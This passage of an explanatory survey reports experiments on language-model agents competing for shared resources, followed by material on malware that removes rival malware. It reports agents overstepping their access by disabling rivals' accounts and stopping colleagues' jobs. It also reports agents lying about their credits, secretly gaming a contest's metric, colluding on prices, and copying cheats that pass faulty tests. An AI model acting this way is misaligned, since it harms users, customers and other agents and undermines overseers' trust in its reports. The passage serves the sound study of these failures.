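Mohammadi and Yavari also tried three ways to make two of the worst offenders behave better. In the first, the agents' instructions included moral guidance from the start. In the second, a program tracked each agent's conduct and, after enough violations, added a sentence in which the agent described feeling guilty and wanting to make amends. It added a similar sentence about satisfaction after helpful acts. The third did the same and also stored the guilt messages in the agent's memory. The table gives the average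 number of times the four agents together used the grid.

| Model and supply of power | Guidance from the start | Messages after actions | Messages and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, scarce | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, scarce | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, plentiful | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, plentiful | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

Mohammadi and Yavari conclude that feedback after the act works much better than guidance beforehand. That is clearly true of Qwen when power was scarce, but Gemini showed almost no difference unless the feedback messages were also saved to memory. When power was plentiful, guidance from the start worked better for both models than feedback messages that weren't saved. The "guilt" was also text, so in all three versions the researchers changed the agents' conduct by changing what they read.

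### Three copies with incompatible tasks

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published in August 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an experiment in which agents fought over a real program instead of simulated energy. The researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. They had four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes with each model.

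Only one language could win here, whereas computing units can be divided. All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage those agents. Agents disabled their rivals' accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Some of the hostile programs could copy themselves. The agents improvised these attacks with a computer administrator's ordinary powers. Nobody had told them to attack or given them a list of methods.

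The researchers sorted the episodes by how they ended. In a settlement by force, one agent locked the others out. In a settlement by passivity, all but one gave up. In a truce, all three agreed on a way to end the conflict. Some episodes reached none of these outcomes within four hours.

Most episodes with the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or remained unsettled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Mythos 5 ended about 118 of its 120 episodes (98 percent) in a truce.

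This figure describes how the conflicts ended, so it doesn't measure how often agents disabled their rivals along the way. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by locking out the others, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. Those truces were possible because a lockout, unlike permanent destruction, can be reversed.

One Mythos Preview agent considered removing its rivals' access. It called the idea "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable for everyone. Waiting was risky, as in the first-strike models, because each agent could expect the others to consider the same move. Anthropic warns that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action sooner.

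Agents stopped fighting when they worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't simply hostile. They left one another explanations and apologies, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to decide. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" while it had behaved badly. Asking a human was probably best for the users, since only they could decide which language they wanted.

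In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents decided among themselves who would take over by holding a contest. Each agent would build its version of the program, and the one that performed best would win. This resembles the rule of respect for possession, because the agents settle the dispute by a difference they can all observe instead of fighting. If the users care about performance, the winner also has a better claim than an owner that merely arrived first.

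However, someone has to choose what the contest measures. The agent working in the programming language Rust expected to win on speed, and looked for measures that would seem neutral while favouring it. In its private reasoning, it warned itself not to look as if it were "metric shopping". The two losers accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions. None of the three users had agreed to the contest, and two of them got nothing from it. It was also easier for the losers to concede because they lost only a task.

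### Copies that act alike

The same study includes conflicts in which no agent attacked another. In one experiment, agents managed jobs for a system that could accept only a limited number. They had no way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested access up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. Each agent could improve its chances by asking more often, but the others did the same. As in a Tullock contest, if every agent had halved its requests, their relative chances would have stayed the same.

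Anthropic attributes such failures partly to how similar the agents are. Copies of a model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, even when they have many options. When 30 agents began building a game at the same time, 18 gave their version of the code the same name. When the agents in a group could build anything impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to one another adopted the same strategy and then all defected at once, which sharply reduced their rewards.

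In the Hawk-Dove game, agents can do much worse when they all make the same choice at once than when they choose independently. Suppose the prize is 40 units, an injury loses an agent 100 units, and each agent attacks 40 percent of the time. If the agents choose independently, an attacker often meets an agent that retreats, and the average payoff is 12 units per encounter. If they are copies that always make the same choice, they fight in 40 percent of encounters, averaging −30, and share peacefully in the other 60 percent, averaging 20. Their overall average is then 0.4 × (−30) + 0.6 × 20 = 0, even though they attack no more often.

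Similarity can also help agents avoid conflict, though sometimes at the expense of others, such as customers. In a pricing experiment, three to eight agents sold goods bought at the same wholesale price. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own profit, and it could win customers by undercutting the others, which economists would expect to push prices down toward cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

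Agents can also avoid getting in one another's way by dividing up the work. Teams of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents edited the same files and often made conflicting changes. The largest Sonnet 4.6 team proposed 876 changes and the largest Opus 4.6 team proposed 980, but few became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided this problem by mostly keeping to their own files, much as the programs written for Gathering divided the orchard into territories. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still had a high proportion of their changes accepted. The games were poor whichever model built them, so avoiding conflict didn't mean the agents had worked together well.

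Agents had less to fight over when they searched for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, where one agent's failure to find a flaw didn't spoil another's work. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. However, the group processed about four times as much text and could search more widely. In the areas assigned to the separate agents, both approaches processed a similar amount of text per flaw found.

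A truce also requires agents to judge whether to believe each other. In one test of this, an agent made decisions using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time even as the lies became more frequent, whereas the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. In another test, each of four agents held facts that the others lacked, and the facts they all had pointed to the wrong answer. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for the other models. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Better judgement may help explain Mythos 5's many truces, but neither test involved a conflict between agents.

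### Cancelling a colleague's work

The experiment in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) is the most similar to the shared server. Between four and sixteen simulated researchers each gave an agent a list of jobs to run overnight. The jobs shared one computing budget, which was too small to complete them all. The tool for managing jobs also let an agent stop or shrink another researcher's job. Such tools have everyday uses, so including one was less of a hint than a command labelled "attack" would have been.

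Two GPT-5.6 models and Qwen3.8-max often took over the budget this way, stopping or shrinking colleagues' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per episode, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 also judged whether agents had obtained consent, so a different judge might give somewhat different counts.

Episodes with such interference usually produced more valuable work than other episodes of the same scenario. This may be because stopping an unimportant job can free computing power for an important one, but it may also be because the teams in those episodes were more active. Less active teams tended to score lower, and agents that do nothing can't interfere with anyone. Many agents did nothing, especially in large teams. In teams of sixteen, only 10 percent of Sonnet 5 agents and 25 percent of GPT-5.6-sol agents acted. The scores also measure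 the whole team's work, so they don't show whether the agents that stopped other people's jobs did better for their own users.

Opus 5's restraint left much of the budget's value unused. Its teams achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, whereas a single Opus 5 agent serving all the users achieved 64 percent. Agents in the teams rarely took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved the results of Claude teams of every size, even when the leader could only give advice.

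A clear rule could also largely replace a leader. In a related experiment, four agents had to get their users' code changes into a release before a deadline, with too few testing machines for all of them. Opus 5 teams achieved 81 percent of the best possible value, and 97 percent when every agent knew the release manager's order of priority and a leader told the last in line to drop out. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a leader. Like respect for possession, the known order settled whose turn it was, so the agents had little to fight about.

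### Fifteen days without supervision

These conflicts lasted a few hours at most. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Agents needed credits to restore their energy, and died if their energy ran out. They could earn credits through grants that their neighbours voted on, or steal up to 10 at a time. They could also punch one another and set fire to buildings. No single action killed a rival, but a vote of 70 percent could remove one permanently.

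Four towns each used a different model, and a fifth mixed all four. All five towns had the same instructions, roles and starting conditions. The crime figures in the table come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's earlier report on the same experiment.

| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Punches, thefts and fires |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
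| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |

The number of crimes agents committed was a poor predictor of whether they survived. The Gemini agents committed the most crimes and all survived, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed almost none and died within a week because they neglected their energy supply. The Grok town lasted only about four days. Each row comes from one representative run. Repeated runs had similar outcomes but different numbers, and the models were cheaper versions that their developers have since replaced.

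Agents in the peaceful Claude town competed by lying about their credits. They told neighbours that they had none left and would shut down without help, when records showed that they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such false claims, more than in any other town, although an agent that told the same lie to five neighbours counted five times. Like bluffers in the Hawk-Dove models, these agents tried to gain resources without a fight by misrepresenting their condition.

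The later paper counts 237 crimes and threats in the mixed town, fewer than the first report's total. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, were responsible for 216 of them. Agents running Grok there committed violations in 0.4 percent of their actions, compared with 4.6 percent in the town where every agent ran Grok. The other agents may have restrained them, or they may have had fewer attacks to respond to.

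The two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three violations in 8,168 actions. All three came from one agent, Kade, which threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Flora had already burned down Kade's home twice. Kade's behaviour is close to that of Maynard Smith and Price's Retaliator, which fights only when attacked. This suggests something more limited than Emergence AI's interpretation, which is that safe agents can learn unsafe behaviour from their peers. A Claude-only town could not have revealed a tendency to retaliate, because no agent there attacked first.

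The instructions encouraged some of the conflict. Agents had to keep up their "influence", and one suggested way was to "assert social dominance through physical interactions", including punches, though the same passage described violence as criminal. The intelligence specialist's role included the advice "take what you can", and the conflict mediator's job was to "manufacture productive conflict". The instructions reserved arson for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which may have encouraged agents to play such a character. This wording may well explain much of the violence in the towns where violence occurred, but it can't by itself explain why Gemini agents committed hundreds of crimes and Claude agents none, because every town used it.

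### Trained habits and selection

None of these experiments let successful behaviour spread through reproduction. Most had no reproduction. Agents in the mixed town approved the creation of a newcomer, but it never appeared. Agents did reproduce in Masumori and Ikegami's experiments, but all agents in a population had the same model and instructions. Deaths can also change the makeup of a mixed population, but a single town with three survivors is too small to show which habits this favours. The results therefore mainly show how particular models respond to particular situations.

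Those responses are partly the result of selection during training. A forum post about Anthropic's study, *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, offers the guess that Mythos 5's cooperation came from deliberate training rather than emerging by itself. If so, the truces show that a developer can train agents to be peaceful, but not that peaceful agents would outlast aggressive ones without anyone selecting for peacefulness.

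Customers might even prefer agents that lock out their rivals. A firm that judged its agents only by whether they finished the rewrite would choose such an agent over one that stopped and asked a human to settle the conflict.

Such selection could also work faster if wording easily changes behaviour. If a different description of the situation is enough to make an agent more aggressive, a firm doesn't have to train a new model. It can rewrite the instructions, keep the version that brings in the most resources and give it to every copy the same day. This would work better on some models than on others. Adding one sentence apparently made GPT-4o attack occasionally rather than frequently, while Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often with and without it.

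## Which strategies spread in populations of language-model agents

Several experiments have used simple games to study selection among language-model agents. Some experiments copied the highest earners, some discarded the lowest, and some let agents see and imitate one another's work. Agents in these games could exploit rivals but not disable them, so a strategy disappeared only when the selection rule removed it or agents stopped choosing it.

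### How likely the players are to meet again

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in a series of Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments. Most tournaments had 24 players: two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten fixed programs, such as tit for tat. In each round, both players got 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 point if they both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 points and the other got nothing. After every round, the match had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending, depending on the tournament. The models were told this probability and instructed to maximise their total score.

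Every agent played every other agent in each of five phases. Between phases, the researchers divided each strategy's average score per move by the mean across strategies, squared the result, and multiplied the strategy's number of copies by it. For example, if a strategy had two copies and scored 20 percent above the mean, it would get 2 × 1.2² = 2.88 copies, which rounds to three. The table shows the results for the stronger pair of models.

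| Chance that the match ends after each round | Final copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash | How often Gemini cooperated | Final copies of GPT-4o mini | How often GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 85% | 3 | 88% |
| 25% | 2 | 77% | 2 | 87% |
| 75% | 16 | 2% | 0 | 96% |

The payoffs explain why defection won in the last tournament. Suppose an opponent cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. Cooperating with it earns 3 points per round, while always defecting earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. If the match has a 25 percent chance of ending after each round, it lasts four rounds on average, so cooperating earns 12 points and defecting earns 8. At 75 percent, it lasts 1.33 rounds on average, so cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 5.33. Both earn the same at 50 percent. When matches were short, Gemini almost stopped cooperating,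 while GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever and had died out by the third phase.

The other eight players left at the end followed "suspicious" tit for tat, which opens with a defection. Gemini almost always defected too, so most matches among the survivors would have earned each side about 1 point per move, compared with 3 when both sides cooperate. Gemini had the largest share of the population, but no cooperators were left for it to exploit.

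At 10 percent, the most successful player was a fixed program that guessed its opponent's strategy and chose the best reply, growing from two copies to seven. At 25 percent, no strategy gained or lost a copy. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe this as a balancing point between cooperation and exploitation, but their rounding rule could also produce it. A strategy with two copies gains a third only if it scores about 12 percent above the mean, and loses one only if it scores more than 13 percent below. Smaller advantages would add up over many generations in a large population, but here rounding removed them between phases.

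A further tournament, with a 10 percent chance of ending, added Claude 3 Haiku to the other two models. All three cooperated at least 92 percent of the time. Each started with four copies. Gemini rose to six and Claude to five, while GPT-4o mini fell to three. The researchers ran each tournament only once, so gaps of one or two copies mean little. The result with a 75 percent chance of ending is much clearer. Newer models have since replaced all three.

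*CoopEval* (2026) used the replicator equation to project how a population of different models would change. Some models that did well in the initial mixture lost out as higher scorers became more common.

### Whether cooperation builds up over generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) uses a game in which agents can only give or keep units. Each of 12 agents starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the agents form pairs, and one member of each pair may give some of its units to the other, which receives twice that amount. No pair meets twice, so a donor can't expect the same agent to give back, but it can see how its partner has treated others. The six richest agents then continue to the next generation. Six new agents join them, and each writes its own strategy after reading the survivors' strategies. The experiment runs for ten generations.

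This selection rule seems to favour hoarding. Suppose a donor with 10 units gives 5 to a partner that also has 10. Their combined total rises from 20 to 25, but the donor now has 5 and its partner has 20. Since only the richer half survives, the gift lowers the donor's chance of surviving and raises its partner's.

Generosity can survive if agents give only to those with a good record. According to theory that Vallinder and Hughes review, this rule resists free riders when qb > c, where q is the chance of knowing a partner's record, b is what the recipient gains and c is what the giver gives up. Here the recipient gains twice what the giver gives up, so agents would need to know their partners' records more than half the time. The rule has the same weakness as Maynard Smith and Price's Retaliators, because agents that give to everyone do equally well while there are no free riders.

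Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative over the generations, and their strategies punished free riders in increasingly elaborate ways. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed little sign of building on earlier strategies, and GPT-4o agents became less trusting. When agents could also give up resources to punish others, only Claude's populations did better. Results varied between runs of the same model, apparently because small differences in the first strategies had lasting effects.

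Selection may not have caused these changes. New agents wrote their own strategies, so Claude might have made each version more cooperative than the last no matter which agents survived. Pilgrim and colleagues note that Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged this possibility, and they address it with a neutral condition in their own experiment.

### Newer models

Newer models still mostly favour cooperation, at least when they write strategies for long matches. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, using three forms of request. The models turned these into programs, which played 1,000-round Prisoner's Dilemma matches with the same payoffs as Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments.

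Each simulated population had 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes. For each match, an agent drew a strategy at random from those written for its attitude. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied, and each copy replaced another agent. This continued until only one attitude remained. In some simulations, each move had a 10 percent chance of turning into its opposite by mistake. The table gives the percentage of 500 simulations that ended with only aggressive agents, for the most direct form of request.

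| Model that wrote the strategies | 4 of 12 aggressive at the start | Same, with mistakes | 8 of 12 aggressive at the start | Same, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| Expected if copying were random | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

Selection worked slightly against aggressive agents even when they started with a majority and players made mistakes. Eight aggressive agents out of twelve would take over the population 67 percent of the time by luck alone, and they did so slightly less often than that. Across all three forms of request, aggressive agents did better than chance only when players made mistakes, and only with strategies from the two Gemini models. The highest takeover rate was 77 percent, with strategies from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

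In games without mistakes, the cooperative strategies succeeded by resisting exploitation. When Claude's aggressive and cooperative strategies met, each side averaged about 1.89 points per round, so the aggressor gained almost no lead. Cooperative strategies earned nearly 3 points against each other, compared with 1 for aggressive strategies. Mistakes probably reduced the cooperative strategies' advantage, because a single accidental defection can start repeated retaliation between two cooperative players.

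One type of prompt made the model criticise and rewrite its strategies. With it, Claude's aggressive agents won 23 percent of simulations, up from 2 percent, when the three attitudes started in equal numbers and no agent made mistakes. They won more often partly because the rewritten "aggressive" strategies were much less aggressive. When these strategies played cooperative ones, the two sides together earned about 5.59 points per round. A round earns the two sides 6 points in total if both cooperate and at most 5 otherwise, so both must have cooperated in at least 59 percent of rounds.

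Rankings of companies' models don't carry over reliably from one experiment to another. OpenAI's GPT-4o did worst in Vallinder and Hughes's giving game, but its GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four newer models. Zúñiga Bolívar also notes an apparent conflict with *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, the study in which customers imitate more successful peers and newer models led to worse outcomes for the population. The difference may come from the copying rule or from having hundreds of agents instead of twelve.

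The game also affects which strategies a model can write well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied the replicator equation to programs written by agents with three kinds of goal. They suggest that the cooperative programs did well in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma because strategies like tit for tat are effective and easy to write. Cooperation in another game, played on a grid, requires reasoning about space and time that is harder to code.

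### Taking turns and hoarding

Agents can also share a resource by taking turns. The biologist Philip Crowley modelled animals that remembered earlier conflicts with the same opponent, and two kinds of strategy evolved. In the first, one animal always played hawk and its opponent always played dove. In the second, they swapped roles after every conflict. Both avoid fighting once the roles are settled, but only the second gives the animals equal shares. On the server, two agents that take turns with a block of 40 units average 20 each.

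In *The Prices of Autonomy in Resource Division*, Chris Santos-Lang reports tournaments like Axelrod's in which the players divided scarce resources. The clear winner used a turn-taking scheme too complicated to follow without a computer, and hoarding backfired against advanced turn-takers. Santos-Lang argues that this refutes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2012 proposed resource acquisition as a goal that would help almost any advanced AI achieve its other goals.

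The result is evidence against trying to take everything from opponents that can respond. It doesn't show that resources are useless, because players win such a game by obtaining them. A turn-taker that ends up with more than a hoarder has acquired resources more effectively, and those resources would still be useful to an AI with some other goal.

Critics of Santos-Lang also object that the players were equally strong, and that an advanced AI might invent moves the game didn't include. Disabling a rival is one such move. In a tournament like Axelrod's, each program plays its full schedule and no move can remove an opponent, so a hoarder has to keep facing the players it has provoked.

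The option to disable a rival could reverse the result. Suppose two agents on the server take turns claiming the 40-unit block, and after each encounter there is a 90 percent chance of another. Each can expect 200 units in total. An agent that disabled the other at the start and took every block could expect 400. Even if a failed attack left it with nothing, attacking would yield more on average than taking turns if it succeeded more than half the time, ignoring the units used in the attack.

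Unequal control can also make selfishness the better strategy, even without an attack. *Generosity, selfishness and exploitation as optimal greedy strategies for resource sharing* (2019) models two players that repeatedly divide a resource, where one player chooses the division in each round. Generosity can benefit the chooser because a healthy partner may share with it later. A player that chooses much more often than its partner has less reason to be generous, because it has little to gain from the partner's future generosity. When a selfish division gave the chooser three-quarters of the resource, selfishness was always best if a reward one round later counted for less than half as much as an immediate one.

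Wolfram objected that Axelrod's tournament included only the programs people happened to submit, and the same objection applies to Santos-Lang's. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, points out that Axelrod's 1980 tournament had only 14 strategies and participants received preliminary results that may have influenced what they submitted. Santos-Lang has released the software and invites critics to propose a hoarding strategy that would win. If nobody finds one, turn-taking will look stronger within that game, but the challenge can't test attacks that the game leaves out.

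Language-model agents seldom take turns without help. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) studied pairs that negotiated over resources for several rounds. In many of the games, the best joint result required one agent to accept less than the other, so taking turns would have been a natural way to share the loss. The higher reward went to a different agent from one round to the next only 16.3 percent of the time, and pairs kept alternating for four rounds only 2.2 percent of the time. Pairs did change the division after 84.3 percent of rounds with a poor result, so they weren't simply repeating themselves.

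### Learning to compete for a limited supply

Turn-taking is harder when agents can't communicate and must all decide at once. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Neil Johnson had seven agents repeatedly choose whether to request a unit from a supply that could serve between one and six of them. If too many requested one, the system overloaded. Johnson varied how scarce the supply was, whether the agents used different language models, whether they learned from their results, and whether they formed groups, or "tribes".

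The models were tiny, with at most 410 million parameters, and were used only to predict the next number of requests from the recent ones. A separate setting determined how far each agent followed this prediction or did the opposite, and learning changed only that setting. The agents did not reproduce, but a habit could spread if several of them learned it.

For comparison, Johnson used agents that ignored history and made requests at random, with a probability equal to the supply divided by the number of agents. When the supply could serve fewer than four of the seven agents, these random agents caused the fewest overloads. Identical agents that learned caused the most, because they could all move together. Using different models reduced this herding, but those populations still did worse than random choice. Once the supply could serve at least four agents, populations that combined different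 models with learning did best, and overloads became rare as the supply grew further.

Seven agents usually split into two opposing tribes of three, with one agent left over. Agents in the same tribe tended to act alike, but three agents acting together cause smaller swings in demand than seven, so tribes helped when the resource was scarce. Johnson measures the largest possible swings by adding the squares of the group sizes, which gives 3² + 3² + 1² = 19 for the tribes and 7² = 49 for a single herd of seven. In populations of 15, tribes reduced the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when the supply could serve 40 percent of the agents. When it could serve 67 percent, tribes raised the rate by 8.9 points because they left demand less evenly spread.

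The tribes were part of Johnson's program, which tracked each agent's loyalty and moved the agent to another tribe when its loyalty fell too low. The experiment therefore shows how tribes affect demand, but not whether language-model agents would form them on their own.

Johnson also reports that some agents profited greatly from scarcity, but they won mostly by holding back and rarely obtained the resource. An agent won a round if it obtained the resource or if it held back during an overload. When the supply could serve only one agent, tribal agents that followed their predictions won 84.2 percent of rounds. The system overloaded in 91.5 percent of rounds, so these agents could have obtained the resource in at most 8.5 percent and must have won at least 75.7 percent by holding back.

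Larger models had similar trouble. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, put three or four agents in a version of the game where they knew the size of the supply. Groups of larger commercial models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, overloaded the system in 72.5 percent of rounds, compared with 53.8 percent for groups of smaller ones. Random choice would have overloaded it in 26 percent of rounds with three agents and a supply of one, and in 31 percent with four agents and a supply of two. The runs with large and small models also differed in other ways, so model size may not explain the whole gap.

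About 27 percent of the agents in that study behaved aggressively, 25 percent conservatively and 48 percent opportunistically. None settled into steady random choice, which would have caused fewer overloads. Agents that draw the same conclusion from the same history will tend to make requests together, much as the copies in Anthropic's experiments made the same choices at once. Selecting agents for better predictions might not solve this, because a prediction stops being accurate when every agent acts on it.

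### Copying a method that works

Copying spreads a strategy fastest when agents can see exactly how it works. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Sumer Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. An agent could submit honest code and fail, stop and report the fault, or cheat by writing code to produce the answer the test required. The automated checker accepted any program that passed the visible tests, so only agents that cheated could succeed.

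Most of the experiments used the OpenAI model GPT-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Part of this gap may exist because teams with only honest work in their records had problems on which cheating was harder or less tempting.

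Experiments in which Vaid chose the contents of the record avoid that difficulty. The table shows how often agents cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Other Claude models may not resist copying in the same way. Vaid cites Hu and colleagues (2026), who found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

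The record contained both a working way to cheat and a sign that the system would accept it, and each had an effect. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told in their instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, even though they had seen nobody cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that saw them still cheated. Rejected cheats stayed in the record, where other agents could copy them, whereas selection in an evolutionary model removes a losing strategy along with the agents that follow it.

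Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours, but not whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent in each network always cheated. In networks without warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Some cheating may also have started independently, because in a separate test 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail.

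Warnings worked best before the system accepted a cheat. When the 64 honest agents planted in each network posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12 percent of agents were cheating after three rounds. In smaller teams, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning if the record didn't show whether the cheat had succeeded, but 82 percent cheated if the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat.

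Cheating persisted only while agents could remember the earlier cheat. In a single conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a second problem, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem. A shared code library or training set might preserve a cheat for longer, but these experiments tested neither.

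Cheating in these experiments harmed no other agent, so an agent that refused to sabotage a rival might still have copied it. But sabotage could spread in the same way if an automated check recorded that an agent had finished its job but not that it had stopped another agent's job to do so. Vaid recommends that systems label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. On a shared server, the equivalent would be to check what happened to the other agents' jobs before recording an agent's method as a success.

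## What deployed software shows

Programs have been removing one another from computers since the 1980s, when a virus called Den Zuk tried to replace an earlier one called Brain. Graham Cluley's *Cryptominers killing cryptominers to squeeze more out of your CPU* describes that case and a later one, in which the Klez virus tried to remove the Code Red worm. No researcher set up these contests or gave the programs a list of actions to choose from. They arose because the people who wrote the programs wanted to control computers that rival programs had already infected.

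### Miners that remove other miners

A cryptocurrency miner earns money by doing calculations, so its income depends on how much processor time it gets. Criminals install miners on other people's computers, and several often end up on the same machine. If two equally demanding miners share a processor, each gets about half the processor time, and one that stops the other roughly doubles its income. In the mathematical models, attacks are most advantageous when the attacker keeps the victim's whole share, as it does here.

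*The Crypto Miners Fight For CPU Cycles* (Mertens, 2018) described a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner and then stopped its rivals. The script stopped any program on a list of 33 names, mostly used by other miners, however little processor time the program was using. It stopped better-known programs, on a second list, only if they were using at least 40 percent of the processor. If one particular miner was already running, the script didn't start its own, possibly because the same criminal owned both.

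Removing rivals seems to have become common between 2018 and 2020. In August 2018, the SANS Internet Storm Center published another miner's list of targets and said that such lists kept growing. Two years later, Trend Micro's *War of Linux Cryptocurrency Miners* described removal as increasingly common and as one of the first things its samples did on a new machine. The samples stopped rival miners, deleted their traces and tried to keep them from running again. Neither source counts the miners that left rivals alone, so it isn't clear when removal became the norm.

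Attacking rivals takes little effort for each copy of a program, because the developer writes the code once and every copy can use it on every machine. Alert Logic examined a small installer that devoted over half of its code to removing rivals and recognised more than 150 of them by name. Removal can therefore be worthwhile even when there is little to gain. Trend Micro traced three samples to accounts that had earned about US$777 in total.

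The targets adapt too. PC Gamer's *Crypto-hackers have to play 'capture-the-flag in the cloud' to exploit victims' servers* quotes later Trend Micro research, which found that competition for servers pushes criminal groups to get better at removing rivals and at resisting removal. Human programmers do most of the selecting, as they see what rival programs do, rewrite their own and keep the versions that earn money.

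Computer owners also affect which miners survive, because they delete the ones they notice. *New and Improved Cryptominers* (Ullrich, 2018) reported miners that used less processor time to make themselves harder to detect. Suppose a miner that uses the whole processor lasts 10 days before the owner finds it, while one that uses half lasts 40. The first does 10 days' worth of full-speed mining and the second does 20. But a miner that limits its own use still has a reason to remove rivals, because a rival that uses more could slow the computer enough for the owner to investigate and delete them both.

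### Botnets that close the door behind them

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control. The Mirai botnet appeared in 2016 and spread through cameras, routers and other household devices, mainly by trying common passwords. Each infected device searched for others to infect. After someone published Mirai's code, many people made their own versions, and IBTimes UK's *Mirai botnet hackers unleash cyber turf war* soon reported a contest for control of the devices.

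Griffioen (2022), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, analysed this contest using measurements from early 2018, including six weeks of login attempts on 7,500 decoy devices. He identified 39 versions of Mirai. One of the first things a version did on a new device was shut down the services a rival could use to get in. Unlike the miners' lists of targets, this defence works against rivals the malware's author doesn't know about.

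Mirai's hold on a device lasts only until the device restarts, because the program exists only in temporary memory. A restart deletes it and leaves the device open to infection again, so most of the competition was over devices that had just restarted. Devices went an average of 33 hours before their next infection, but only 1.5 hours when the same version reinfected them. Mirai reports every working password to its operator, which makes reinfection easy. Griffioen also suspects that operators watched for devices that dropped out of their networks, though he couldn't confirm this from outside.

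About 28,000 devices passed from one version of Mirai to another at least once during the study, while 175,000 only ever had one version. Of all new infections, 88.5 percent were on devices that some version had exploited before, but in most cases the same version was returning. Reinfecting devices quickly did more to keep them under a version's control than being able to remove a rival. Direct takeovers were possible on some devices with a second entry point, which Mirai could use but failed to close after infecting them.

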